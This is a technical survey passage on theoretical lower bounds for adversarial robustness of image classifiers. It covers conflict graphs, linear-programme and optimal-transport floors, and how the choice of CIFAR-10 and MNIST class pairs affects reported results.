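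Under L∞ budgets, the floor is much less informative. For the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pairs, it was zero at almost every budget below 0.5 and jumped to 50% at 0.5. For cat versus horse, it rose above zero only at budgets above 0.2, or 51/255. Automobile versus truck and 0 versus 4 have no conflicts among their training images at the usual budgets, so both floors are zero there. If a network scores 80% on the automobile and truck training images at 8/255, conflicts in the data therefore don't explain its 20% error.

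Pydi and Jog ran the same calculation for CIFAR-10 classes 3 and 5 (cat and dog), with 5,000 images per class. Cats and dogs look more alike than cats and horses, yet the lowest possible error was still zero at an L∞ budget of 40/255 and at an L2 budget of 3. They thought it unreasonable to expect a classifier to be perfectly robust to very strong attacks, so they repeated the calculation with each image replaced by a Gaussian distribution centred on it, to represent the common practice of adding random noise to training images. With the widest Gaussians, the lowest possible error for cat versus dog at an L2 budget of 3 rose from 0 to 25%.

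The 25% figure is a weak guide to ordinary photographs. The widest clouds have a σ of half the average distance between a cat and a dog, so two clouds whose centres are that distance apart overlap enough to cause a 16% error even with no attacker. The floor of zero at a budget of 3 also means that every cat is more than 6 from every dog, so the noise in each pixel value, taken literally, has a σ above 3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pydi and Jog present 25% as a limit on any algorithm trained with such noise, but it applies only when the test images contain the noise too. A classifier trained on noisy images could do better on clean ones.

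### A floor for the loss that networks minimize

Networks are trained to minimize cross-entropy, so a network could be close to the lowest possible loss and still make more errors than necessary. To test whether this explains the gap between trained networks and the lowest possible error, Bhagoji and colleagues extended the lower bound on error to cross-entropy in 2021.

For each image $v$, let $q_v$ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives the true class under any allowed perturbation. If images $u$ and $v$ conflict, the attacker can turn both into one picture, on which the probabilities of the two classes add up to 1. The floor is therefore the solution of

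$$\min_q\;-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_v\log q_v\qquad\text{with } 0\le q_v\le1 \text{ and } q_u+q_v\le1 \text{ for every conflict}$$

The problem is convex, and Bhagoji and colleagues wrote an algorithm that solves it in tens of seconds, up to 3,000 times faster than a general-purpose solver.

In the example with eight images, a classifier with the fewest errors can give T2's true class a probability of zero. Under cross-entropy, that would make the loss infinite, so the best classifier gives every image's true class some probability. That probability is 1/2 for A1 and T1, 1/3 for T2, 2/3 for A2 and A3, and 1 for the three images without conflicts. The average loss is 0.412. The lowest achievable loss can never exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.693, because a classifier that always gives both classes a probability of one half has that loss.

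They then trained networks on dress versus sneaker and attacked them with the AutoAttack suite. These are the cross-entropy losses on the training images:

| Training | L2 budget 4.6 | L2 budget 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.349 | 0.451 |
| Adversarial training with soft labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |
| Floor | 0.305 | 0.401 |

The soft labels come from the floor calculation. The network trains towards the best achievable probability $q_v$, with a minimum set for the true class, rather than towards a probability of 1 for "dress". Training on these labels removed about half of the gap at 4.6 and almost two-thirds at 5.0.

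The gap in cross-entropy was smaller than the gap in errors, but it didn't disappear. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that training on cross-entropy explains at most part of the excess errors. The gap in cross-entropy may be larger than they measured. A bigger network, ResNet-50, had a measured loss of 0.387 at a budget of 5.0, below the floor of 0.401. No classifier's true worst-case loss can be below the floor on the same images, so the attack probably missed the worst perturbations. AutoAttack stops once it finds a misclassified image, so it can easily understate the highest possible cross-entropy.

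*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) generalizes the transport approach to cross-entropy and many other losses, for any number of classes.

### Why new images are harder

The floor is exact only for the images used to calculate it. Suppose someone labels 5,000 different automobile photographs A or B by tossing a coin for each. At a small enough perturbation budget, no two photographs with different labels can be perturbed into the same image, so the floor is zero. But no classifier can correctly predict the coin-toss labels of new photographs more than half the time on average.

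The floor computed from a sample is, on average, below the true floor, because the best classifier for a sample can fit its particular images. In the 2021 experiments, the floor rose as the sample grew. The share of cross-class pairs that conflict stayed nearly constant, but the number of conflicts per image increased. If 0.1% of pairs conflict, a sample of 100 images per class has about 10 conflicts, and the floor is at most about 5%. With 5,000 images per class, there are about 25,000 conflicts, an average of five per image, and the largest matching could include most of the dataset.

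Bhagoji and colleagues measured the shortfall on two Gaussian distributions, for which they could calculate the true minimum error. It was small in two dimensions and large in 100. In high dimensions, sampled points lie far apart even where the distributions overlap, so the attacker needs a larger budget before any of them conflict. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Photographs don't vary freely in all of them, but the shortfall could still be large.

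An estimated floor well above zero is more useful than a floor of zero, which could mean either that the classes are separable or that the sample is too small to reveal the overlap. If thousands of images per class give a floor of 20%, the true floor is probably at least that high, and there is little point in seeking a better training method at that budget.

Even if the true floor is zero, a network may not learn a robust classifier from the available images. The classifier in the proof looks up which training images are nearby, and nothing guarantees that its answers on new images are correct. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 1.0, Bhagoji and colleagues reduced a ResNet-18 network's training loss under attack to zero, equal to the floor. On test images, its robust accuracy was just above 50%, barely better than always giving the same answer. Its test loss was about 1, worse than the 0.693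 of a classifier that always gives each class a probability of one half. At a budget of 2.0, where the floor is still zero, robust test accuracy fell below 50%.

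## How much the choice of class pair matters

CIFAR-10 has 45 class pairs, and a study that reports only one might have had a very different result with another. When one team trained the same network design on every pair, the average change needed to fool a network was four times as large on the most robust pair as on the least robust. Most of the least robust pairs are two animals. Automobile versus truck is in the least robust third, while 0 versus 4 is probably one of the easier MNIST pairs to defend.

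### All 45 CIFAR-10 pairs

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained a separate convolutional network on each pair, with no adversarial training. Clean test accuracy averaged 94.09% and ranged from 82.60% on cat versus dog to 98.80% on automobile versus horse.

The attack computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and moves the image in a straight line along that gradient. It tests 256 evenly spaced distances, up to 5 in the L2 norm, and records the shortest one that changes the network's prediction. It starts only from images that the network classified correctly.

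The attack succeeded on 69.82% of these test images for frog versus ship, the lowest share of any pair, and on 99.82% for cat versus dog, the highest. The average in the paper's text is 79.48%, but the 45 entries in its table average 89.8%. The minimum and standard deviation in the text match the table, so the stated average is probably an error.

Robust accuracy under this attack is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of images that survived it. At an L2 budget of 5, it is 29% for frog versus ship and 0.1% for cat versus dog, and all 45 networks do worse than a classifier that always predicts the same class.

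The 29% is probably too high, because a single straight line can easily miss the nearest adversarial example. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues tested failed almost completely at a twentieth of this budget.

In a second experiment, Sutton and colleagues retrained nine of the networks with weak random noise added to the training images. For ship versus truck, the share of images they could attack rose from 78% to 95% with one kind of noise and 97% with another, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. The pair went from toughest of the nine by this measure to fifth. Small differences in the share therefore aren't good evidence about the classes themselves.

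The average size of the successful attacks is more useful. These are the test results for selected pairs, from weakest to toughest by that measure:

| Pair | Clean accuracy | Images attacked successfully | Mean attack size (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat v. dog | 82.60% | 99.82% | 0.35 |
| Bird v. cat | 85.20% | 89.96% | 0.37 |
| Cat v. deer | 86.70% | 92.85% | 0.44 |
| Bird v. deer | 87.25% | 99.66% | 0.47 |
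| Deer v. frog | 94.90% | 98.79% | 0.53 |
| Cat v. truck | 95.05% | 78.12% | 0.72 |
| Automobile v. truck | 93.65% | 88.04% | 0.74 |
| Airplane v. automobile | 96.45% | 86.88% | 1.25 |
| Frog v. ship | 97.10% | 69.82% | 1.42 |
| Automobile v. horse | 98.80% | 97.17% | 1.47 |

Sutton and colleagues single out bird versus cat and cat versus deer as much more vulnerable to small attacks, based on plots of the nine pairs with consecutive class numbers. Those plots leave out cat versus dog, the most vulnerable pair of all. Bird versus cat remained the most vulnerable of the nine in both sets of networks trained with weak noise, so this ranking seems more stable than the ranking by share.

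The two measures can give opposite results. Automobile versus horse needed the largest attacks on average, yet the attack eventually succeeded on almost every image. The mean leaves out images that the attack never broke, so it may understate how hard frog versus ship is to attack.

Pairs with higher clean accuracy are usually harder to attack. Across the 45 pairs, the correlation between clean accuracy and mean attack size is 0.84. Deer versus frog is an exception, because the network was right on 94.90% of the images but small changes fooled it.

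Random noise also affects the pairs very differently. For each image that they had successfully attacked, Sutton and colleagues tried 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as large as the one that had succeeded. At least one of these changed the classifier's answer on 0.10% of the images for frog versus horse, 0.75% for automobile versus truck and 16.57% for airplane versus truck. A study that used only one of these pairs could make random noise look harmless or fairly dangerous, depending on the pair.

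### Whether similar classes make weaker pairs

One would expect two classes that look alike to make a weaker pair. Sorting the 45 pairs into animals and vehicles partly confirms this:

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Mean clean accuracy | Mean attack size (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 15 | 90.0% | 0.61 |
| Two vehicles | 6 | 95.4% | 1.04 |
| One animal, one vehicle | 24 | 96.3% | 1.16 |

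Animal pairs are much less robust than the rest, while vehicle pairs are on average only slightly less robust than mixed pairs. Among the vehicle pairs, automobile versus truck (0.74) and airplane versus ship (0.83) have fairly low robustness, but airplane versus automobile and airplane versus truck (both 1.25) are more robust than the average mixed pair.

Some pairs contradict the expectation. Cat versus truck is as vulnerable to attack as automobile versus truck, although cats look nothing like trucks. Sutton and colleagues chose six German traffic signs that look distinct from one another, expecting pairs of them to be more robust. For the median pair they tested, the attack worked on 77% of test images, compared with 53% for pairs of clothing classes from Fashion-MNIST. The comparison is only suggestive because the datasets contain different images.

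### Weak classes in ten-class models

Adversarially trained ten-class models tend to have the same weak classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) tested four training methods against five attacks on CIFAR-10. Cat was the least robust class and automobile the most robust in all 20 combinations. With Mądry and colleagues' training method, accuracy under the PGD attack was 25.3% for cats and 71.6% for automobiles. On MNIST, the gap between the best and worst digits was only about 6 percentage points.

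Later studies found similar gaps. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, measured 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored 17 robust CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard without attacking them. Their score for each class depends on how far a model's confidence in the right answer exceeds its confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. Cat had the lowest score in 13 of the models, and automobile had the highest in 10.

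The models also tend to confuse classes within the same group, such as animals or vehicles. Tian and colleagues attacked all 1,000 cat test images with a variant of PGD that rescales the model's outputs. The model still classified 262 of them as cats, but it classified 641 as other animals, including 254 as dogs, and only 97 as vehicles. Among the vehicle classes, Tian and colleagues describe automobile and truck as one linked pair and airplane and ship as another.

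A class can be robust overall and still belong to a fairly weak pair. Automobile and truck have the two highest robust accuracies in the model trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, but each is a likely wrong answer for the other. A class's robust accuracy counts all wrong labels alike, so it doesn't show how the errors divide among the nine other classes. Experimenters who want a hard pair need the confusion matrix, which gives the number of errors for each combination of true and predicted class.

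### Visual similarity, pixel distance and learned confusion

"Similar" can mean that two classes look alike to people, that their images have nearly the same pixel values, or that a trained model tends to confuse them. The same pairs can rank differently in similarity depending on which meaning is used.

Measuring visual similarity requires human judgements. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) reports 511,400 of them, about 51 for each CIFAR-10 test image, from people who chose among the ten labels. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) analyses these labels and finds a clear separation between animals and objects. Ranking all 45 class pairs by how often people choose one class for an image of the other would test the intuition about similar classes better than sorting the classes into animals and vehicles by hand.

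Dai and colleagues measured the pixel distance from each training image to the nearest image of any other class. The table lists their averages beside two measures of how easily models fail. For each class, the first column of numbers gives the mean attack size from Sutton and colleagues, averaged over the nine pairs that include that class. The second gives the PGD results from Tian and colleagues for models trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues.

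| Class | Mean attack size over nine pairs (L2) | Robust accuracy in a ten-class model | Mean distance to another class (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.74 | 25.3% | 9.93 |
| Deer | 0.79 | 36.7% | 8.22 |
| Bird | 0.81 | 39.1% | 8.48 |
| Frog | 0.89 | 57.4% | 8.72 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 38.6% | 10.04 |
| Horse | 0.98 | 59.5% | 10.05 |
| Truck | 1.01 | 66.8% | 10.91 |
| Airplane | 1.13 | 63.8% | 8.96 |
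| Automobile | 1.14 | 71.6% | 10.84 |
| Ship | 1.19 | 63.1% | 9.23 |

The first two measures agree closely, even though one comes from undefended two-class networks and the other from an adversarially trained ten-class model. Both rank all six animals below all four vehicles, with cat last and deer next to last. This agreement supports Tian and colleagues' view that the weak classes are largely due to the dataset.

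A larger pixel distance between classes does not always mean fewer model failures. Cats are farther from other classes than airplanes and ships are, but models fail on cats far more often. This is probably because many photographs of airplanes and ships have plain backgrounds of sky or water, so their pixel values are close whatever the subject is.

Dai and colleagues computed the optimal robust error, which depends only on pixel distances, for every pair in both datasets, using an L2 budget of 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. Only a few pairs had high values, notably 4 versus 9 and 7 versus 9 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, bird versus deer had the highest value, and bird versus frog and deer versus frog were also high. No pair with cats had a high value, although cats are in all three pairs with the smallest mean attack sizes.

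Average distance between classes doesn't determine the optimal robust error. The digit 1 has the smallest average distance to other classes, 4.33, but neither of the two MNIST pairs with the highest optimal robust error includes it. Many 1s may be close to the same few images of other digits. Each of those images can appear only once in a matching, so many conflicts can still force only a few errors.

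Image backgrounds can affect which classes a model learns to confuse. Tian and colleagues gave the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour, and trained a model adversarially on them. Under attack, the model confused digits that shared a background, regardless of their shapes. On CIFAR-10, replacing the backgrounds of the cat test images with white raised their robust accuracy from 26.2% to 40.3% without retraining. Two classes could therefore make a weak pair because their photographs have similar backgrounds.

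Zhi and colleagues explain the confusion by "semantic distance", meaning how close two classes are in meaning. But they judge that distance from the internal features of an ordinarily trained network. Their evidence therefore shows that the same classes are hard for two networks to separate, but not that people see those classes as close in meaning.

### Automobile versus truck and 0 versus 4

Automobiles and trucks look alike, and trained models tend to confuse them, but the two classes are far apart in pixel distance. The pair's mean attack size is 0.74, the 14th smallest of the 45 pairs and the smallest of any pair that includes automobiles. The attack sizes vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Yet automobiles and trucks have the two largest average distances to other classes in CIFAR-10.

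Two images conflict at an L2 budget of 4 if they are at most 8 apart. An automobile's nearest neighbour from any other class is 10.84 away on average, so its nearest truck is on average at least that far away. Few automobiles and trucks are therefore likely to conflict, which is consistent with the pair not being on the list of hard pairs. If a network is weak on this pair at a smaller budget, the cause is more likely what it learned than overlap between the images.

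The digits 0 and 4 look different, since a 0 is a closed loop and a 4 has mostly straight strokes. Zeros are also farther from other digits than any other class in MNIST, at 7.07 on average. At a perturbation budget of 3, images conflict if they are at most 6 apart, so 0 versus 4 probably has a low optimal robust error. The digit 4 is much harder to defend when the other class is 9, so a high score on 0 versus 4 is weak evidence that a method will work on the rest of MNIST.

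### Which pairs to report

The same class numbers refer to different classes in different datasets, so comparing datasets by class number mixes differences between the datasets with differences between the pairs. Classes 0 and 1, which Xue and colleagues used, are airplane and automobile in CIFAR-10, one of its tougher pairs, but airplane and bird in STL-10, a similar collection of larger photographs. Classes 3 and 5, which Pydi and Jog used, are cat and dog in CIFAR-10 but dress and sandal in Fashion-MNIST.

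Reporting all 45 pairs is the best solution when computing time allows. It also prevents selective reporting, where researchers try many pairs and publish the one that favours their method. If two methods are equally good on every pair, a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate will still find a significant difference on about two of the 45 on average, and researchers could publish one of these as a win for either method. There is no sign of this in the studies described here, but readers can't rule it out when a paper reports one pair without explaining the choice.

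If running every pair would take too long, researchers can draw several at random, as Yadav and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. The attack sizes from Sutton and colleagues help estimate how many are enough. They average 0.96 over all pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so a single random pair typically differs from the average by about a third. The standard error is 0.13 for the average of five random pairs and 0.09 for the average of ten. Researchers should draw the pairs before training anything, keep the ones they draw, and report each pair's score, since a complete failure on cat versus dog might not show in the average.

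Using a single pair can be reasonable if the researchers choose it in advance and explain why it suits their claim. Cat versus dog is a good choice for testing whether a defence works on a hard pair, but it would be a poor choice for estimating typical performance. Automobile versus horse would be a poor choice for either purpose.

### When one pair is enough

The 2019 formula by Bhagoji and colleagues for the optimal robust error holds for any two distributions, so one of the 45 class pairs in a ten-class dataset is enough to show how it works on real images. One pair can also disprove a general claim. Their result on cat versus horse shows that adversarial training can fail to find an error-free classifier for the training images even when one exists.

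A single pair is much weaker evidence when the claim is about a whole dataset. Bhagoji and colleagues, for example, used cat versus horse to infer that CIFAR-10's classes are unusually well separated. At an L2 budget of 4, the optimal robust error for that pair is still close to zero, while bird versus deer has the highest error of all 45 pairs. The distances that Dai and colleagues measured do suggest that CIFAR-10's classes are farther apart than MNIST's, but the difference would have looked smaller with bird versus deer.

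## What limits on pairs imply for ten classes

At a given perturbation budget, the optimal robust errors for the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs limit the optimal robust error for the ten-class task but don't determine it. If the pairwise errors average $\bar a$, the ten-class optimum can be as low as $\bar a$ or as high as $9\bar a$. Finding its exact value requires knowing which images conflict, and sometimes whether an attacker can turn three or more images into the same picture.

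### What the pairwise floors prove

A minimum error rate on one pair also implies one for the ten-class task, though a lower one. Automobiles and trucks make up a fifth of CIFAR-10. Any ten-class classifier can be turned into a two-class classifier by treating every answer other than "automobile" as "truck", which adds no errors on these images. So if every two-class classifier fails on at least 10% of them, every ten-class classifier does too, and therefore fails on at least 2% of the whole dataset.

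If all 45 floors are zero, no two images of different classes conflict, and the ten-class floor is also zero. This holds for the CIFAR-10 training images at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. A zero floor for automobile versus truck does not imply a zero floor for any of the other 44 pairs.

When some floors are positive, they also give an upper limit. For each pair of classes, take the smallest set of images that a classifier must give up on, and set all 45 of these sets aside. No conflicts remain, so some classifier is right on everything else. With $n$ images per class, a pair with floor $a_{ij}$ loses $2n\,a_{ij}$ images out of a total of $10n$, which gives

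$$\text{ten-class floor}\;\le\;\frac15\sum_{i<j}a_{ij}\;=\;9\bar a$$

The floor reaches this limit if, for example, only one of the 45 pairs has conflicts. The lower limit, $\bar a$, is harder to prove.

### The conflict hypergraph

A conflict graph records which pairs of images an attacker can turn into the same picture. For more than two classes, Dai and colleagues also record larger groups. A *hyperedge* is a set of images, each from a different class, for which at least one picture lies within ε of every image. The images and their hyperedges make up the *conflict hypergraph*. With ten classes, a hyperedge can contain up to ten images. Any smaller group taken from a hyperedge is also a hyperedge, because the same picture is within ε of every image in the group.

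Under an L2 budget, a group of images forms a hyperedge if the images fit in a ball of radius ε. Under an L∞ budget, the group forms a hyperedge if no pixel value differs by more than 2ε between any two of the images. Three images that conflict in pairs therefore always conflict as a group under L∞, but may not under L2.

As in the two-class cross-entropy calculation, let $q_v$ be the lowest probability that a classifier gives to the true class of image $v$ under any allowed perturbation. For $N$ images, the floor comes from a linear programme, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

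$$\text{optimal robust error}=1-\max_q\frac1N\sum_v q_v\qquad\text{with } q_v\ge0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e$$

(A single image counts as a hyperedge, so no $q_v$ exceeds 1.)

Every classifier satisfies these constraints, because its class probabilities add up to 1 on the picture that the images share. Conversely, for any values of $q$ that satisfy the constraints, some classifier achieves them. On each picture, it gives each class the largest $q_v$ among that class's images within ε. The images that supply these values all share the picture, so they form a hyperedge and the values add up to at most 1. The classifier can give any leftover probability to any class.

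With two classes, no hyperedge has more than two images, and the programme gives the same answer as the matching formula.

### Three images with identical pairwise floors

If one automobile image, one truck image and one ship image all conflict with each other, each of the three class pairs has two images and one conflict, so its floor is 50%. The three-class floor depends on whether some picture is within reach of all three images.

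If there is no such picture, the constraints are

$$q_A+q_T\le1,\qquad q_A+q_S\le1,\qquad q_T+q_S\le1$$

Adding them shows that the three values total at most 3/2. A classifier reaches this total by giving each image a value of 1/2, so its accuracy and error are both 1/2.

If all three images share a picture, then $q_A+q_T+q_S\le1$. The best accuracy falls to 1/3 and the lowest error rises to 2/3. (Dai and colleagues use the same example, but the formulas in their text give the accuracy and label it as loss.)

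The same three images can be in either situation, depending on the budget ε. Suppose each is at an L2 distance of 8 from the other two. Each pair conflicts once ε reaches 4, but no picture is within ε of all three until ε reaches 8/√3, or about 4.62. At that point the three-class floor rises from 50% to 67%, while the pairwise floors don't change.

The range is wider with ten classes. Suppose there are ten images, one from each class, and every two are a distance of 8 apart. Every pairwise floor is then 50% from ε = 4 upwards. The ten-class floor is also 50% at ε = 4, but it rises to 90% by ε = 5.37, where a single picture is within ε of all ten images. At ε = 4, the ten-class floor equals the average of the pairwise floors, so the lower limit of $\bar a$ can't be raised without more information.

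### A game in which the classifier gets a clue

Dai and colleagues use lower bounds on error for pairs of classes to derive a ten-class bound by considering an easier task. Before showing the classifier the perturbed image, the attacker must name two classes, one of which is correct. If the two are automobile and truck, the classifier faces the two-class task, so its error is at least the lower bound for that pair. Removing this information can't reduce the classifier's error, so the lowest achievable error in the easier task is also a lower bound for the ordinary ten-class task.

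The attacker chooses the wrong class at random, knowing the true class but not the image. Let $s_{ij}$ be the probability of naming class $j$ when the true class is $i$. With ten equally large classes, their Lemma 3 gives the bound

$$E_{\text{pairs}}=\max_s\;\frac1{10}\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}s_{ij}\,a_{ij}\qquad\text{with } s_{ij}=s_{ji}\ge0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij}=1\ \text{ for each } i$$

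The condition $s_{ij}=s_{ji}$ prevents the named pair of classes from revealing the correct one. If the attacker always named "truck" for automobiles but "ship" for trucks, a classifier given the pair "automobile or truck" could answer "automobile" without using the image.

One possible strategy is to sort the ten classes into five fixed pairs, which gives the average of the five pairs' floors. Another is to name each of the nine wrong classes equally often, which gives $\bar a$, the average of all 45 floors. The maximum is at least as large as either average, which proves the lower limit stated at the start.

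The bound can still be far too low, because the attacker has to choose the second class before seeing the image. Suppose each of the ten classes has nine images, every pair of classes has exactly one conflict, and no image is in more than one conflict. Each pair then has one conflict among 18 images and a floor of 5.6%, so $E_{\text{pairs}}$ is also 5.6%. But every classifier makes at least one error on each of the 45 conflicts, so the true ten-class floor is 45 errors in 90 images, or 50%.

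An attacker who sees the image first can always name the class of the image it conflicts with. The lowest error in this version of the game is the solution to the linear programme with only the two-image conflicts, which we can call $E_2$. If the attacker must name $m$ classes instead of two, the programme includes hyperedges of up to $m$ images. Longer lists help the classifier less, and a list of all ten is no help at all, so

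$$E_{\text{pairs}}\le E_2\le E_3\le\dots\le E_{10}$$

where $E_{10}$ is the true ten-class floor. In the example with 90 images, $E_2$ is already exact. For three images that share a picture, both $E_{\text{pairs}}$ and $E_2$ are 1/2, and only $E_3$ reaches the correct 2/3.

### Why random answers can help with three classes

When each pair of the three images shares a picture but all three have none in common, a classifier must answer at random to reach the minimum error of 50%. A *deterministic* classifier, which always gives the same answer for the same picture, has an error of at least 2/3. Random answers help only if the attacker can't predict them.

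With two classes, randomizing a classifier's answers gives no advantage over a deterministic classifier. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) proved this in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* for general data distributions as well as finite sets of images. An optimal random classifier can be made deterministic by answering "automobile" whenever it gives that class a probability of at least $t$. The deterministic classifier is also optimal for almost every $t$ between 0 and 1.

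This follows from drawing $t$ at random between 0 and 1. An automobile keeps its correct label if $t$ is no higher than the lowest probability of "automobile" that the attacker can reach. The chance of that is the lowest probability itself, which is also the random classifier's success rate on the image. The same argument works for trucks, using the highest probability of "automobile" within reach. The average error over all thresholds therefore equals the optimal error. Since no threshold can have a lower error than the optimum, almost every threshold must achieve it.

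This argument works only when a single probability decides between the two classes. A three-class classifier has two independent probabilities, and no single threshold reproduces its behaviour.

Ordinary image networks are deterministic, since they return the class with the highest score. Their floor, $E_{\text{fixed}}$, is therefore at least as high as $E_{10}$ and sometimes higher. The best deterministic classifier is right on the largest set of images in which no two conflict. Larger hyperedges don't change this set, because the images in a hyperedge of three also conflict in pairs. A full list of two-image conflicts therefore determines $E_{\text{fixed}}$ exactly, even though the 45 pairwise floors don't.

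That set is hard to find because the matching shortcut for two classes fails with three. If three images all conflict with each other, the largest matching contains only one pair, but a deterministic classifier has to give up robustness on two of the images. Finding the largest conflict-free set in a general graph is NP-hard, and even a good approximation is hard to find.

Dai and colleagues instead use a random procedure to find a reasonably large conflict-free set. In its simplest form, the procedure puts the images in random order and keeps each one that comes before all the images it conflicts with. An image with $k$ conflicts is kept with probability $1/(k+1)$. Their version uses the solution for $E_2$ to make the images that should be given up unlikely to come early in the order. The share of images left out is an upper bound on $E_{\text{fixed}}$, and so on the true ten-class floor.

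### How tight the bounds are on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues computed these bounds for the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets under L2 budgets. The running times below are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4.

| Bound on the ten-class floor | Information used | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| $E_{\text{pairs}}$ | The 45 pairwise floors | 328 s |
| $E_2$ | All two-image conflicts | 188 s |
| $E_3$ | Conflicts of up to three images | 10,414 s |
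| $E_4$ | Conflicts of up to four images | Over 24 hours |
| Upper bound | Two-image conflicts and a random order | 192 s |

$E_{\text{pairs}}$ was much lower than $E_2$ because only a few class pairs have high floors, and the attacker can't fully exploit all of them at once. The two hardest MNIST pairs, 4 versus 9 and 7 versus 9, both include 9, so labeling more images of 9 as 4 means labeling fewer as 7.

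$E_{\text{pairs}}$ wasn't faster to compute in this test, although it would be if the 45 calculations ran in parallel. It is mainly useful at larger budgets, where the other programmes become too slow. At smaller budgets, computing $E_2$ is better than combining 45 separate results if the images are available.

Conflicts among three or four images made little difference to the bound at small budgets. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, including about 3 million three-image and 10 million four-image conflicts didn't change it. The number of conflicts is a poor guide to their effect because a few images can appear in millions of them. If the best classifier already misclassifies those images, the extra constraints don't increase its error.

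A three-image conflict matters most when the solution for $E_2$ gives each of the three images a probability near 1/2, because the three probabilities then add up to about 1.5. Dai and colleagues found many values near 1/2 only at larger budgets. In three-class tasks small enough to solve exactly, $E_2$ fell noticeably below the true floor only when that floor was above about 40%.

At small budgets, the upper bound is close to $E_2$, so the true ten-class floor lies in a narrow range. The gap between the upper bound and $E_2$ widens sharply from a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. At smaller budgets, neither larger conflicts nor random answers can change the floor much.

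As with pairs, the floors tend to rise with the number of images. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 at a budget of 3, the floor was 8.8% with 1,000 training images per class and 11.0% with the full training set. On the test set, which has about 1,000 images per class, it was 7.7%.

### The gap to trained networks in 2023

Dai and colleagues also compared the floors with the errors of networks trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes a network for changing its output when an attacker perturbs the image. They used 1,000 training images each of airplanes, birds and ships. At a perturbation budget where the floor was close to zero, the network's error on the training images was still about 60%, compared with 67% for always giving the same answer.

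Larger networks helped at a budget of 1 but made little difference above it. The researchers also left out the images that even the optimal classifier can't reliably get right, in case these were disrupting training. At a budget of 3, this raised the error on the full training set from 57% to 64%.

The gap was larger than earlier studies had found with two classes, and Dai and colleagues suggest that robust training has more trouble fitting data with more classes. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because a network that learns nothing has an error of 50% on a balanced pair and 67% on three classes. If the lowest possible error is zero in both cases, training that fails completely leaves a larger gap with three classes. The experiments also differed in their images and training methods.

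On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the best certified model found on a leaderboard had an error of 60% at a budget of 1.0 and 80% at 2.0, while the lower bound on error was zero at both. These figures are from 2023, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

### The attacker's side of the problem

The linear programme finds the best classifier, but one can also calculate the floor by finding the best attack. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) does this by extending the two-class transport theorem. Its version also covers continuous distributions, which have infinitely many possible images.

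Each of $N$ images starts with a weight of $1/N$. The attacker moves this weight to pictures within ε of the image and may split it among several. On each picture, the classifier does best to name the class with the most weight, so its best accuracy is the sum of these largest weights. The attacker tries to make this sum as small as possible, and the floor on the classifier's error is 1 minus the smallest sum.

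In the three-image example, each image has a weight of 1/3. If all three share a picture, the attacker moves all the weight there. The largest weight from any one class is 1/3, so the floor is 2/3. If the images share pictures only two at a time, the attacker moves half of each image's weight to each of its two shared pictures. Each of the three pictures then receives 1/6 from each of two classes. The largest weights at the three pictures add up to 1/2, so the floor is 1/2.

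The number of possible groups makes this hard to compute for many classes. With ten classes of only 100 images each, there are more than $10^{20}$ ways to pick at most one image from each class. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, therefore limit the attacker to merging at most $m$ images at a time, which gives the same $E_m$ as before. They also prove how much this can lower the result:

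$$E_{K}-E_m\;\le\;\sum_{k>m}\Big(\frac km-1\Big)\Lambda_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. In the best unrestricted attack, $\Lambda_k$ is the sum of the largest class weights over all pictures where exactly $k$ classes meet. For three images that share one picture, $\Lambda_3$ is 1/3, so restricting the attacker to two images at a time lowers the result by at most (3/2 − 1) × 1/3 = 1/6, which is the difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

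The 2024 paper gives two algorithms. One solves the linear programme directly. The other, based on the Sinkhorn method, solves a smoothed version by repeatedly rescaling the weights. It still runs at budgets where the direct method becomes too slow, but its answer is somewhat too low. With 100 images from each of the ten classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, $E_2$ and $E_3$ were nearly identical when the floor was below about 30%.

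The paper also compares $E_2$ and $E_3$ with the exact floor on four classes of 50 images each. $E_2$ usually matched the floor up to about 30%, but fell below it at larger budgets, especially under L∞. This fits the geometry of L∞, where three images conflict as a group whenever every two of them do.

Ignoring larger conflicts can make the floor much too low. Penka (2024), in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification*, deliberately chose data where this would happen: ten heavily overlapping synthetic classes, and 30 classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Dai and colleagues saw no such effect on CIFAR-100, probably because they tested smaller budgets.

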